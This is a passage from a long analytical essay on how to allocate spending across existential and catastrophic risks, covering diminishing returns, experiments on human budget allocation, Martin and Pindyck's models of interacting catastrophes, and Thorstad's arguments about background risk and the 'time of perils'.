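The second row comes from *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, an EA Forum post. According to the post, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy used this value in 2021 for the charity evaluator GiveWell, and has more recently thought of grantmaking returns as logarithmic by default, perhaps mostly for convenience.

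The main evidence for logarithmic returns comes from research and industry. Cotton-Barratt proposes a "law of logarithmic returns" for fields with many disparate problems, though he means "law" only in the sense of Moore's law. If it holds and a field's resources grow exponentially, its output should grow linearly. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly while resources have grown exponentially. Nicholas Rescher found the same pattern in 1978 for first-rate scientific discoveries. Cotton-Barratt also points to experience curves, in which each doubling of production cuts a product's cost by a fixed percentage.

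He cautions that drug approvals may have slowed for reasons other than researchers having made the easy discoveries first. He also expects returns to be higher than the law implies near the start of a field's life and lower near the end. A study he cites by Roland Wagner-Döbler counted first-rate contributors to scientific fields and found logarithmic behaviour in mature fields but square-root behaviour in young ones. If AI safety is still young in this sense and nuclear arms control is mature, spending on AI safety would have to quadruple before the value of the next dollar halved, while spending on nuclear arms control would only have to double.

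None of this evidence measures existential risk. Researchers can count drugs and discoveries each year, but they can't plot the frequency of existential catastrophes against spending. Even if a field's output of papers grows logarithmically, risk need not fall at any particular rate. Economic models therefore have to assume a curve for the returns to spending. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, for example, assumes diminishing returns to both safety research and influence over AI development.

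Jones assumes that risk falls exponentially with spending, down to a floor that no amount of spending can remove. Each equal increase in spending removes the same share of the removable risk that remains. In his baseline, half of the risk is removable, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of that. He also tries values from 0 to 99 per cent for the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, a range that shows how uncertain this figure is.

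Tractability on this curve is zero when nobody is spending anything, rises with spending, and eventually falls as the floor gets close. At Jones's baseline optimum of spending 15.8 per cent of GDP, his formulas imply a tractability of about 0.27, which is 27 times the figure he offers as a plausible minimum in his opening calculation. Under the tractability-times-odds rule, that much uncertainty about one risk's tractability matters far more than any complementarity in the range of Ord's estimates.

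If an outside change halves nuclear risk, the funder should cut nuclear spending by a fixed sum under an exponential curve, but by a roughly fixed percentage under constant tractability. Before the freed money is redistributed, the fixed sum equals what the funder would have had to spend to halve the removable risk, since the outside change has already halved it. If the nuclear programme's budget was smaller than that sum, the funder should close the programme. Under constant tractability, the funder should never close a programme completely, because the first few dollars in any field are enormously valuable.

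Exponential curves also limit how much is worth spending in total. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2002 result by Gordon and Loeb about protecting computer systems. Under broad assumptions about how spending prevents breaches, the best investment is at most about 37 per cent, or 1/*e*, of the expected loss. An exponential curve without a floor gives exactly this limit. But the result concerns a firm's financial loss, and it doesn't determine how to divide money among several risks.

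Some fields may achieve nothing until they reach a minimum size. *Modelling Sex Ratio and Numbers for Translocation in Meta-Population Management*, a paper about moving animals between populations, finds that when returns are zero below a threshold and diminish above it, the best policy is to give equal amounts to only as many recipients as the budget can properly support. Suppose several identical projects each achieve nothing with their first million dollars, and after that achieve the square root of every further million. With 10 million dollars, funding ten projects equally would achieve 0, funding one would achieve 3, and funding five at 2 million each would achieve 5. The threshold applies to a project's total funding from all donors, so a small donor can still do good by adding to a project that others have already funded past the threshold.

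Returns might also increase at first, for example if early grants train the people who make later grants useful. Spreading money across fields is then a mistake until a field has passed that stage. If progress in each of two fields equals the square of its funding, splitting a budget of 1 equally achieves a quarter in each field, or half in total. Giving everything to one field achieves 1. The next dollar is equally valuable in both fields at the even split, so a funder who checked only that condition would choose the worst division. Cotton-Barratt expects higher returns near the start of a field, but this doesn't imply that returns increase at first, because they can start high and diminish from the first dollar.

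### How people divide such a budget

Elga and colleagues also tested whether people divide a budget the way their straight-line model recommends. They recruited about 3,600 Americans online and kept the 2,072 who passed an attention check. Each participant played the director of an organisation that reduces existential risk, and divided an imaginary 100 million dollars among three independent disasters. Each task gave the probability of each disaster and how much spending the whole budget on it would reduce that probability. They chose 120 tasks so that the best answers ranged from spending everything on one disaster to splitting the budget evenly. Each participant did six of these tasks in the first experiment.

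Participants spread their money too evenly. The researchers measured spread by entropy, which is zero when all the money goes to one risk and about 1.10 when three risks get equal shares. The best allocations had an average entropy of 0.83, the same as a split of 68, 21 and 11 per cent. Participants' allocations averaged 1.03, the same as a split of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. The researchers seem to have compared the average allocation for each task. If so, averaging may have produced some of the evenness, because the average is an even split when half the group gives everything to one risk and half gives everything to another.

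A second finding, which doesn't depend on entropy, is that participants took too little account of how likely humanity was to survive each risk in the first place. They did give more money to risks that money could easily reduce, as they should. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple formula, with one weight for addressability and another for baseline survival, to both the participants' allocations and the best ones. The participants' weight on addressability was about 80 per cent of the weight in the best allocations (2.39 against 2.98), but their weight on baseline survival was only about a quarter of the corresponding weight (0.97 against 3.63).

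Rewording the problem didn't help people divide the budget better. The first experiment described the effect of spending as a reduction in the chance of disaster. In a second experiment, one group read about increases in the chance of avoiding disaster, and another also saw the factor by which the whole budget would multiply that chance, which contains the same information as complacency. For the three risks in the table above, the factors would be 3.5, 2.25 and 1.06, which make the order of priority obvious if you know what to look for. Both groups' allocations were close to those in the first experiment, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.90. The multiplying factor may have confused people, since 59 per cent of the group that saw it failed the attention check, compared with about a third of the others.

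One test for differences between the wordings compared average allocations and found a difference of exactly zero. This result is uninformative because the three shares in every task add up to 100 per cent, so they always average a third. The researchers also ran a regression designed for shares of a whole and found no significant effect of wording.

Other experiments have found the opposite mistake. *The Worst-First Heuristic* (Lewis, Feiler and Adner, 2022) reports nine studies, with 3,653 participants, of situations in which success requires two independent events. Suppose one event has a 20 per cent chance and the other 40 per cent. Raising the 20 to 35 is as good as raising the 40 to 70, because either change lifts the chance of success from 8 to 14 per cent. Most participants preferred to improve the less likely event, and people did so even when improving the other was worth slightly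 more. In a study of managers, 87 per cent chose to improve the less likely event. Lewis and colleagues warn that policymakers with this habit would neglect threats that look less severe but are easier to reduce.

The difference between the tasks may explain the conflict. Lewis and colleagues offered two improvements of nearly equal value, so the lower starting probability stood out. Elga and colleagues gave people six numbers and a sum to divide, which makes an even split an easy answer. Inattention may also matter, because the preference often reversed among the inattentive participants whom Lewis and colleagues excluded. The experiments suggest that people handle baseline survival badly, but they don't establish that people generally neglect the worst risk.

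The experiment by Elga and colleagues has other limits, most of which they acknowledge. The participants were members of the public, and policymakers might do better. The tasks also used straight-line returns. With diminishing returns, the best allocations would often be more even, so the habit of spreading money, which counts as a mistake in these tasks, might serve people fairly well elsewhere. In the invented example with nuclear war, pandemics and AI, an even three-way split before the thaw would do about as well as 93 million dollars divided perfectly. Wasting 7 per cent of the budget in this way is much less serious than losing eight percentage points of survival, as in the straight-line example.

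The risks in the tasks were also far higher than most real estimates. The researchers drew survival probabilities at random between 1 and 99 per cent, and required that even spending the whole budget could not make survival certain. Probabilities drawn this way average about one in three, which would give about a 4 per cent chance of surviving all three disasters, though the later selection of tasks may have changed this. Ord's estimate of total risk implies an 83 per cent chance of surviving the coming century.

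*People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* reports an experiment closer to realistic conditions. Participants played 100 rounds for real money, and in each round they had a 2.5, 5 or 10 per cent chance of losing their whole bonus and being unable to earn more. Each 2p they invested halved the risk for that round, so returns diminished steeply. The best policy is to reduce the risk to about the same level whatever its starting level, which means spending about 4p more on a 10 per cent risk than on a 2.5 per cent one. People spent too much on the small risks and too little on the large ones, and they lost everything more often than they would have with the best policy. They chose how much to invest each round rather than dividing a fixed sum, but they again treated unequal risks too equally, and neither high risks nor linear returns can explain that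 mistake here.

Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers a few complete budgets, each labelled with the total existential risk it would leave, so that nobody has to compare projects one by one. They didn't test this, but one of the studies by Lewis and colleagues gives it some support. The bias towards the less likely event disappeared when people chose between two complete gambles instead of deciding which part of one gamble to improve. The bias remained when people saw the overall chance of success but still had to decide which part to improve.

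## Catastrophes that leave survivors reverse the result

Independent extinction risks are complements because after one catastrophe there is nothing left for another to destroy. But most of the disasters that governments plan for would leave survivors, who would be poorer and might suffer more from a second loss. If so, reducing nuclear risk makes preventing a pandemic less valuable, and the two risks are substitutes.

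Martin and Pindyck's *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) assumes that each catastrophe destroys a fraction of what people consume. It measures the value of averting a catastrophe by society's *willingness to pay*, the largest share of consumption that society would permanently give up to avert it.

Their result depends on *relative risk aversion*, $\gamma$ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When consumption rises by 1 per cent, the value of one more unit falls by about $\gamma$ per cent. If $\gamma$ is 2, halving someone's consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much to them.

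### Two catastrophes that each halve consumption

Suppose two catastrophes are certain to happen at some future date unless society averts them, and each would halve consumption. With $\gamma=2$, the welfare from consuming an amount *C* is −1/*C*, which is always negative, but only comparisons matter. Adding the two periods without discounting gives these totals, before any costs.

| | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
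|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 1/4 | −1 − 4 = −5 |
| Avert one | 1 | 1/2 | −1 − 2 = −3 |
| Avert both | 1 | 1 | −1 − 1 = −2 |

Giving up a fraction *w* of consumption in both periods divides welfare by 1 − *w*. Society's willingness to pay to avert one catastrophe, with the other still coming, is therefore the *w* that solves −3/(1 − *w*) = −5, which is 0.40. If the other catastrophe didn't exist, the equation would be −2/(1 − *w*) = −3, and *w* would be 0.33. Removing one catastrophe therefore lowers the value of averting the other. Averting both is worth 0.60, because −2/(1 − 0.60) = −5, which is less than the 0.80 obtained by adding the separate values of 0.40 for each.

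Now suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35 per cent of consumption. Each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test on its own, since 0.40 is more than 0.35. Averting one catastrophe brings welfare to −3/0.65, or −4.62, which is better than −5. Averting both leaves society with 0.65 × 0.65 of its consumption and brings welfare to −4.73. The best policy is to avert exactly one, and either will do because they are identical. Once one has been averted, averting the other is worth only 0.33, which is less than the 0.35 it costs.

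### Why risk aversion has to exceed one

When a society has already lost half its consumption, the second catastrophe destroys a quarter of the original amount instead of a half. But each unit it destroys is worth $2^{\gamma}$ times as much to people. When $\gamma$ is 2, each unit is worth four times as much, so the second catastrophe does twice as much harm as the first. When $\gamma$ is 1, the two effects cancel, and when it is below 1, the second catastrophe does less harm than the first. The same example with other values of $\gamma$ gives these results.

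| γ | Willingness to pay, other catastrophe present | Willingness to pay, other catastrophe absent | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.25 | complements |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.27 | complements |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | no interaction |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.33 | substitutes |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.37 | substitutes |

In the first row, a unit of consumption is worth the same to rich and poor, so later welfare is the product of the fractions of consumption that the two catastrophes leave behind. These fractions multiply just as the probabilities of survival did, so the catastrophes are again complements.

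Economists who study finance and the wider economy usually put $\gamma$ between 2 and 5, which would make substitutes the normal case. However, *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) cites evidence that people with 1 per cent more income pay only about 0.5 or 0.6 per cent more to avoid a given risk of death, which Kaplow (2005) argues is inconsistent with a $\gamma$ above 1. The direction of the effect depends on whether $\gamma$ is above 1, so the disagreement matters more here than in most uses of the number.

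### Choosing among several catastrophes

With more than two catastrophes, Martin and Pindyck find that society can't judge them one at a time. Let $w_i$ be the willingness to pay to avert catastrophe *i*, with all the others present, and let $\tau_i$ be the cost as a share of consumption. Convert both into units of welfare:

$$B_i=(1-w_i)^{1-\gamma}-1,\qquad K_i=(1-\tau_i)^{1-\gamma}-1$$

The best set of catastrophes to avert is the one that maximises

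$$\frac{1+\sum B_i}{\prod(1+K_i)}$$

where the sum and the product cover only the catastrophes in the set. Benefits add up while costs multiply, so each further project has a higher hurdle to clear.

In one of their examples, $\gamma$ is 2. Averting the first catastrophe costs a third of consumption, and society would pay up to half. Averting the second or the third costs a fifth, and society would pay up to three-eighths for either. At this value of $\gamma$, the ratio above is also the factor by which consumption would have to rise permanently to do the same good.

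| Catastrophes averted | Ratio | Equivalent permanent rise in consumption |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1.33 | 33% |
| First and second | 1.39 | 39% |
| All three | 1.37 | 37% |
| Second and third | 1.41 | 41% |

The best policy is to avert the second and third catastrophes but not the first. Averting those two does more good than averting the first alone, for a slightly larger sacrifice, and once they are averted, averting the first is no longer worth one-third of consumption. A government that chose one catastrophe at a time would miss this policy. It would start with the first, which is the right choice if only one can be averted, then add the second, reject the third and stop after giving up 39 per cent of consumption.

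Small catastrophes can interact in the same way if there are enough of them. Suppose society faces many identical ones, and would pay 2 per cent of consumption to avert any single one, while averting each costs 1.5 per cent. It should avert 17 of them if $\gamma$ is 2, but only six if $\gamma$ is 4.

Martin and Pindyck also apply the rule to seven real threats. They assume that each catastrophe strikes at random, can recur, and permanently reduces consumption, which otherwise grows by 2 per cent a year. They also assume that society discounts future welfare by 2 per cent a year.

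| Catastrophe | Expected strikes per 100 years | Average loss | Cost of averting | Willingness to pay, γ = 2 | Willingness to pay, γ = 4 | Worth averting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 2 | 17% | 2% | 15.9% | 30.9% | yes |
| Climate | 0.4 | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | 18.0% | only if γ = 4 |
| Nuclear terrorism | 4 | 5.5% | 3% | 8.6% | 14.1% | yes |
| Bioterrorism | 4 | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | 7.9% | only if γ = 2 |
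| Floods | 17 | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | 9.6% | yes |
| Storms | 14 | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | 8.2% | only if γ = 2 |
| Earthquakes | 3 | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% | no |

All seven catastrophes pass the ordinary test at both values of $\gamma$. But when $\gamma$ is 2, society should avert only five of them, leaving out earthquakes and climate. Averting a climate catastrophe costs 4 per cent. Society would pay 4.8 per cent to avert it while the other six threaten, but only about 3.4 per cent after averting the five. When $\gamma$ is 4, climate is among the catastrophes society should avert, because high risk aversion gives much more weight to a rare but severe loss.

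These figures imply a positive cross-elasticity. With $\gamma=2$, a 1 per cent rise in the risk of a mega-virus makes a small reduction in any of the other six risks about 0.19 per cent more valuable. For independent existential risks, the cross-elasticity is negative and smaller in size, at −0.11 when AI risk is 10 per cent.

Martin and Pindyck stress that their inputs are weak. They call the cost of preventing a mega-virus a best guess. Their rate for nuclear terrorism is the average of two forecasts, one of which gave a 50 per cent chance of an attack on the United States in the ten years after 2004. No such attack happened. For climate, they assume a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe within 50 or 60 years, although the survey of studies they cite put the chance of 5–7°C of warming by the end of the century at 5 to 10 per cent. Choosing the wrong set of catastrophes to avert would cost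 fairly little. When $\gamma$ is 2, averting all seven instead of the best five would be like losing about 1 per cent of consumption. When $\gamma$ is 4, averting all seven instead of the best four would be like losing about 2 per cent.

### Lost lives

Pandemics do most of their damage by killing people. The influenza of 1918–19 killed about 4 or 5 per cent of the population of Europe and the United States but hardly reduced the survivors' consumption. The seven-catastrophe calculation treats deaths as lost consumption, with each 1 per cent of people killed counting as a fall of about 5 per cent in everybody's consumption. A virus that kills 3.5 per cent of people therefore counts as a 17.5 per cent fall.

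The later paper by Martin and Pindyck models deaths separately. It uses the *value of a statistical life*, which scales up what people pay to avoid small risks of dying. If people will each pay 9,000 dollars to remove a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, the value of a statistical life is 9 million dollars. Most estimates lie between three and ten times a person's lifetime consumption, and the paper uses seven. With $\gamma=2$, a death then does as much harm as cutting one person's consumption by 88 per cent.

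In the model, pandemics only kill people and economic contractions only make them poorer. In the milder of two scenarios, pandemics occur about twice a century and kill 4 per cent of people on average, while contractions occur about every 13 years and average 12 per cent. With $\gamma=3$, society would give up about 10 per cent of its consumption to end pandemics and 23 per cent to end contractions. In the harsher scenario, it would give up 18 and 31 per cent.

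Each threat still makes averting the other more valuable, even when deaths are counted. The effect is stronger for pandemics, where willingness to pay to end them would be about a third lower without the risk of contractions. In the milder scenario, willingness to pay to end contractions would be about 13 per cent lower if there were no pandemics.

This result relies on valuing a life at a fixed multiple of consumption. When a society's consumption halves, the money value of a life halves too. But with $\gamma=2$ each unit of money counts four times as much, so a death counts as twice as bad as in the richer society. Many people would reject that. If a death were equally bad at every level of income, poverty would give no extra reason to prevent pandemics.

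Two catastrophes that kill people but do no other harm would be weak complements under the same measure of welfare, which counts each person equally. If one disaster kills a tenth of humanity and another then kills a tenth of the survivors, the second kills only 9 per cent of the original population, and each of those deaths counts no more than it would have without the first disaster. The seven-catastrophe calculation hides this by converting deaths into lost consumption, which makes two deadly pandemics look like substitutes.

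The size of the willingness to pay is also doubtful. Martin and Pindyck point out that if a life is valued at seven times lifetime consumption, the lives of all Americans would be worth about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of the country's output over the next 40 years. A multiple of three would roughly halve the willingness to pay to end pandemics.

### From partial loss to extinction

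What decides the sign is whether two catastrophes together do more harm than the sum of what each would do alone. Let *a* and *b* be the harms that two independent catastrophes would do separately, and *h* the harm if both happened. The second has probability *q*. If it doesn't happen, preventing the first avoids a harm of *a*, and if it does, preventing the first avoids the additional harm, *h* − *b*. On average, the value of preventing the first is

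$$(1-q)\,a+q\,(h-b)=a+q\,(h-a-b)$$

If *h* is more than *a* + *b*, this rises with *q*, and the risks are substitutes. If *h* is less, they are complements.

If each catastrophe halves consumption and $\gamma$ is 2, later welfare falls from −1 to −2 after one catastrophe and to −4 after both. The harms *a* and *b* are then each 1, the harm *h* is 3, and the value of preventing the first catastrophe is 1 + *q*. If *q* falls from 10 per cent to 5, prevention becomes 4.5 per cent less valuable. If the catastrophes instead cause extinction, all three harms equal the value of the future, *V*, and the value of prevention is the survival product, *V*(1 − *q*), which rises by 5.6 per cent for the same fall in *q*.

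Extinction is the extreme case of lost lives rather than lost consumption, since nobody remains to become poorer. Extending the model to a 100 per cent loss of consumption doesn't give the extinction result. When $\gamma$ exceeds 1, welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so a second loss becomes ever worse in the model.

The formula also applies when one catastrophe is partial and the other is total. In the table, $\gamma$ is above 1 and the partial catastrophes reduce consumption.

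| Risk that falls | Effect on the value of preventing a partial loss | Effect on the value of preventing extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Partial loss | lower | slightly higher |
| Extinction | higher | higher |

If a partial loss becomes less likely, preventing extinction becomes slightly more valuable because the future it saves would be richer. Two risks are therefore substitutes only if both would leave survivors, or if the first disaster would make the survivors easier to wipe out.

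Most climate and nuclear scenarios belong in the first row. The estimates of catastrophic warming that Martin and Pindyck cite put the loss at 10 to 30 per cent of world output, which is far from extinction. Martin and Pindyck don't model nuclear war, but the superforecasters put the chance of one that kills a tenth of humanity at 4 per cent, and Ord puts the chance of an existential one at 0.1 per cent. Together these estimates suggest that only about 1 in 40 such wars would be an existential catastrophe, though the comparison is loose because they come from different people answering different questions.

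The answer for the foundation with the good news about nuclear war then depends on what its biosecurity programme prevents. Suppose a nuclear war with survivors would halve consumption, $\gamma$ is 2, and pandemics also do their damage by reducing consumption. Halving a 4 per cent risk of such a war makes preventing a survivable pandemic about 1.9 per cent less valuable. Halving the 0.1 per cent existential risk from nuclear war makes preventing extinction 0.05 per cent more valuable. The whole programme loses value if survivable pandemics account for more than about 3 per cent of the good it does. Somebody who cares mainly about people alive today would surely put the share higher than that, but somebody who thinks extinction is thousands of times worse might not. The AI safety programme gains a little value if its only purpose is to prevent extinction.

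### How much depends on the model

The assumption that catastrophes strike repeatedly at a constant average rate affects the size of the interaction more than its sign. In the example with two halvings, each catastrophe happens only once and the risks are still substitutes. But in the seven-catastrophe model, permanent losses accumulate over an unlimited future, which makes background risk look very important. The total becomes infinite when $\gamma$ reaches about 4.3, so the results for $\gamma = 4$ are close to the point where the model breaks down. Martin and Pindyck accept that a climate catastrophe would probably happen only once and that its likelihood should rise over time. Losses may not be permanent either. The later paper cites a study by Nakamura and colleagues in which countries on average regained about half the output they had lost in an economic disaster. If people have mostly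 recovered from a nuclear war before a pandemic arrives, they are hardly poorer, so the interaction mostly disappears.

The models also treat society as a single typical consumer, so they assume every loss falls on everyone equally. If a flood impoverishes one half of a population and a drought the other half, the two harms add up, but if both strike the same poor farmers, the second does much more harm than it would have done alone. Climate damage and the effects of a regional nuclear war would both fall very unevenly, but averages for the whole economy don't show whether they fall on the same people.

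Some of the stranger results arise only when projects take a noticeable share of the world's consumption. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2014), an earlier version of the paper, considers eight invented catastrophes with randomly chosen costs and benefits of up to half of consumption. The ordinary rule of averting whatever is worth more than it costs picks the right set only while $\gamma$ is below about 1.1. Dividing every cost and benefit by ten raises that limit to about 2.2. It also matters that costs and benefits change the level of consumption. In a footnote to the published version, Martin and Pindyck concede that if both changed its growth rate instead, society could judge each catastrophe on its own. They prefer levels because that is the convention and they find it more reasonable to treat costs that way.

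A foundation's spending is tiny compared with the world economy, so it will never have to leave out the most serious catastrophe because averting it would make everyone too poor. Background risk still affects the value of its work, because that effect depends on the size of the catastrophes, not the size of its budget. In the seven-catastrophe model, a fall in one risk lowers the value of small reductions in all the others by the same percentage. A foundation choosing between preventing floods and preventing bioterrorism could therefore ignore news about mega-viruses, just as one choosing between two independent extinction risks can ignore news about a third.

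## How long the saved future lasts and how good it is

The future is worth more if later centuries are safer, because it then lasts longer. The survival product leaves this out, since it assumes that the future has a fixed value, which humanity either secures or loses this century. A lasting fall in nuclear risk raises the value of AI safety work in two ways. It makes nuclear war less likely to undo the success of that work this century, and it lengthens the future that the work protects. In some models the second effect is a thousand times as large as the first.

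### The same risk in every century

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, extends a simple model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, and he returns to it in *High risk, low reward*. Every century that humanity survives is worth the same amount *v*. Every century carries the same existential risk *r*, and a catastrophe ends everything. Humanity gets through the first *i* centuries with probability $(1-r)^i$, so the expected value of the future is

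$$v\left[(1-r)+(1-r)^2+(1-r)^3+\dots\right]=v\,\frac{1-r}{r}$$

The whole future is worth as much as four centuries if existential risk is 20 per cent a century, but 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1 per cent a century.

Now suppose somebody lowers this century's risk by a small amount δ and leaves all the later risks as they were. Surviving this century secures the century itself, worth *v*, and the chance of everything afterwards, worth $v(1-r)/r$. These add up to $v/r$, so the cut is worth

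$$\frac{\delta v}{r}$$

The *r* in this formula comes entirely from later centuries, because this century's risk drops out, as it did from the survival product. Only the risk that persists after this century reduces the value of work today.

Suppose that AI is an existential risk only during this century, and that afterwards only nuclear war and climate change remain, each at Ord's estimate of 0.1 per cent a century. With a total risk of 0.2 per cent a century, the future is worth about 500 centuries. If the total falls permanently to 0.1 per cent, the future is worth about 1,000 centuries, and AI safety work becomes twice as valuable. In the one-century calculation, the same fall makes AI safety work only 0.1 per cent more valuable.

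The size of the gain depends heavily on the reduction being permanent. If the risk stays at 0.1 per cent for ten centuries and then returns to 0.2 per cent, the value of AI safety work rises by only about 1 per cent.

The doubling also requires that nothing else threatens the later centuries. If engineered pandemics remain a risk of 3.3 per cent in each of them, the same fall in nuclear and climate risk lowers the total risk per century from roughly 3.5 per cent to 3.4, and the value of AI safety work rises by only 3 per cent. If every century also brings a 10 per cent risk from new AI systems, the value rises by less than 1 per cent. In this model, the cross-elasticity with respect to a persistent risk is roughly minus that risk's share of all persistent risk. Reducing the risk of nuclear war could therefore strongly complement AI safety work even if nuclear war is a tiny part of this century's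 risk, provided it makes up much of the risk that remains afterwards.

The effect is stronger still if later centuries are worth more than this one. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first, the value of surviving this century is $v/r^2$, and halving the persistent risk quadruples it. Thorstad also discusses a model by Christian Tarsney in which humanity starts settling other stars after a thousand years and spreads in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. The number of settled stars then grows roughly with the cube of time, so halving the persistent risk makes the future about 16 times as valuable.

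Population may also shrink. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even without a catastrophe. At that rate, the population would roughly halve every century. If each century is worth half as much as the one before, most of the future's value comes soon, and the permanent fall from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent makes AI safety work only 0.2 per cent more valuable.

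Whether a reduction in risk is permanent can change which risk looks most important. In the constant-value model, if AI poses a 10 per cent risk this century and nuclear war and climate change together pose a 0.2 per cent risk in every century, eliminating the AI risk would be worth 50 centuries. Permanently cutting the other risks by 0.1 percentage points would be worth 450. But Thorstad doubts that anything people do now could lower risk in very distant centuries, since the institutions they founded, or successors to those institutions, would have to last that long.

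### When the danger ends

Many people who think existential risk is high also expect it to fall. According to the *time of perils* hypothesis, humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, and if it survives, the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that many civilisations reach such a period when they discover how to destroy themselves, and that some survive by limiting their new powers while others perish.

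If the danger ends soon, the doubling almost disappears. Suppose that nuclear war and climate change together pose an existential risk of 0.2 per cent a century for five centuries, and that almost no risk remains after that. Humanity's chance of getting through all five centuries is 99.0 per cent. Lowering the risk to 0.1 per cent a century raises that chance to 99.5 per cent, so AI safety work becomes about 0.5 per cent more valuable. The ranking of the two causes also reverses. Eliminating a 10 per cent AI risk is now worth about 22 times as much as halving the other risks for all five centuries.

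| How long nuclear and climate risk lasts | Other risk in later centuries | Cross-elasticity of AI work | Gain if 0.2% falls to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One century | none | −0.002 | 0.1% |
| Five centuries | none | −0.01 | 0.5% |
| For ever | pandemics at 3.3% | −0.06 | 3% |
| For ever | none | −1 | 100% |

The effect can be even larger when a long period of danger comes before a very safe future than when the risk is permanent. If the 0.2 per cent risk lasted for 1,000 centuries before falling to almost nothing, halving it would make AI safety work about 2.7 times as valuable, because humanity would be much more likely to reach the safe period.

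The danger could also fade gradually. How much reducing it adds to the value of AI safety work depends on the total nuclear and climate risk still to come. If the risk starts at 0.2 per cent per century and shrinks by a tenth each century, the total is about 2 per cent, and halving the risk throughout adds about 1 per cent to that value.

Thorstad's examples use a much higher risk during the time of perils, 20 per cent a century. The table gives the value, in centuries, of reducing this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 per cent to 18 per cent.

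| Risk per century afterwards | Two dangerous centuries | Ten | Fifty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

He compares two people who each face a 20 per cent chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should spend heavily on safety, but the second will almost certainly die whatever she does today, so she might do better to enjoy the time she has.

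The comparison assumes that she can change only one day's risk. Suppose humanity faces a 20 per cent existential risk in each of ten centuries, and others will reliably halve the risk in the nine centuries after this one. Work on this century's risk then becomes almost three times as valuable. When risk is this high, work in this century and in later ones are strong complements, and an early effort may be worth little unless later generations keep it up.

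### Will there be a safe future?

Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting the danger to end. People who think the risk is high this century attribute it to technology, and future technology will probably be more powerful. They therefore need to explain why humanity will get so much better at controlling it.

Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser as it develops virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that these would have to grow enormously. For example, a country now has reason to care mainly about its own citizens' survival, while a united world would care about everybody's. But China and India each have more than 15 per cent of the world's population, so uniting would raise the stakes for either of them less than sevenfold, which is far less than the factor by which the argument needs risk to fall.

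Leopold Aschenbrenner proposes an economic mechanism in which risk rises with consumption and falls with the output of a safety sector. As people become richer, further consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so a society that uses its resources well moves workers and research into safety. Risk rises at first and later falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but points out that AI and engineered pandemics become more dangerous through advances in technology, and that consumption plays little part. Safety technology can also bring its own risks, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Real societies probably spend too little on safety, because each country bears only part of the harm from a global catastrophe.

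He leaves out the important argument that advanced AI might end the dangerous period by giving a single authority the power to manage all the other risks. For someone who expects this within the century, nuclear risk matters only until then, and the one-century calculation is about right after all.

### What background risk does to the price of biosecurity

The dispute greatly affects estimates of cost-effectiveness. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost of saving a year of life through biosecurity. They assumed that $250 billion would remove one per cent of the risk of a biological extinction, and that without such an extinction humanity would last a million years with a population of 10 billion. One of their three models of the risk gave a cost of $18 to $50 per life-year. Thorstad objects that some other catastrophe might end this long future early. For a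 reduction that lasts one century, he calculates a cost of $1,800 to $5,000 per life-year if total risk is 1 per cent a century, and $35,000 to $100,000 if it is 20 per cent.

His formula for the cost of a life-year saved through biosecurity simplifies to $25 divided by the biological share of total risk. On Ord's figures for this century, that share is a fifth, so a life-year would cost $125, slightly more than the $100 that Thorstad uses for the best health charities. If every other risk disappeared for good, the cost would fall to $25, making biosecurity five times as valuable. Ending those risks for this century alone would make biosecurity only 16 per cent more valuable.

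These calculations use a single figure for the risk in later centuries, which can be misleading when that risk is unknown. Suppose it is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent a century. The average is about 0.5 per cent, which would give a future of roughly 200 centuries. But a risk of 1 per cent gives 100 centuries and a risk of 0.01 per cent gives 10,000. The expected length is therefore over 5,000 centuries, nearly all of it due to the possibility that the risk is low.

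Bentham's Bulldog (2025) replies to Thorstad mainly by arguing that there is a serious chance that very advanced AI will bring the risk of extinction down to about zero (*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, also published as *Three Mistakes in “Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk”*). Suppose there is only a 10 per cent chance that such a state is possible and, if so, only a 10 per cent chance that humanity would reach it after escaping today's catastrophe. Preventing that catastrophe is then worth a hundredth of what it would be worth if safety were certain to follow, which can still be an astronomical amount.

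This reply seems right about the total value of reducing existential risk, if one is willing to act on small chances of enormous futures. It also weakens the connection between the risks. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that nuclear and climate risk stays at 0.2 per cent a century for ever, and a 1 per cent chance that all risk drops to one in a million per century after five centuries. The expected future is then about 20 times as valuable as it would be if the risk were certain to stay at 0.2 per cent. But halving nuclear and climate risk raises the value of AI safety work by only 5 per cent, because most of the expected value comes from the unlikely safe future, and humanity already had a 99 per cent chance of surviving the five centuries before it.

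| Chance that the danger ends after five centuries | Gain in the value of AI work when 0.2% falls to 0.1% |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 84% |
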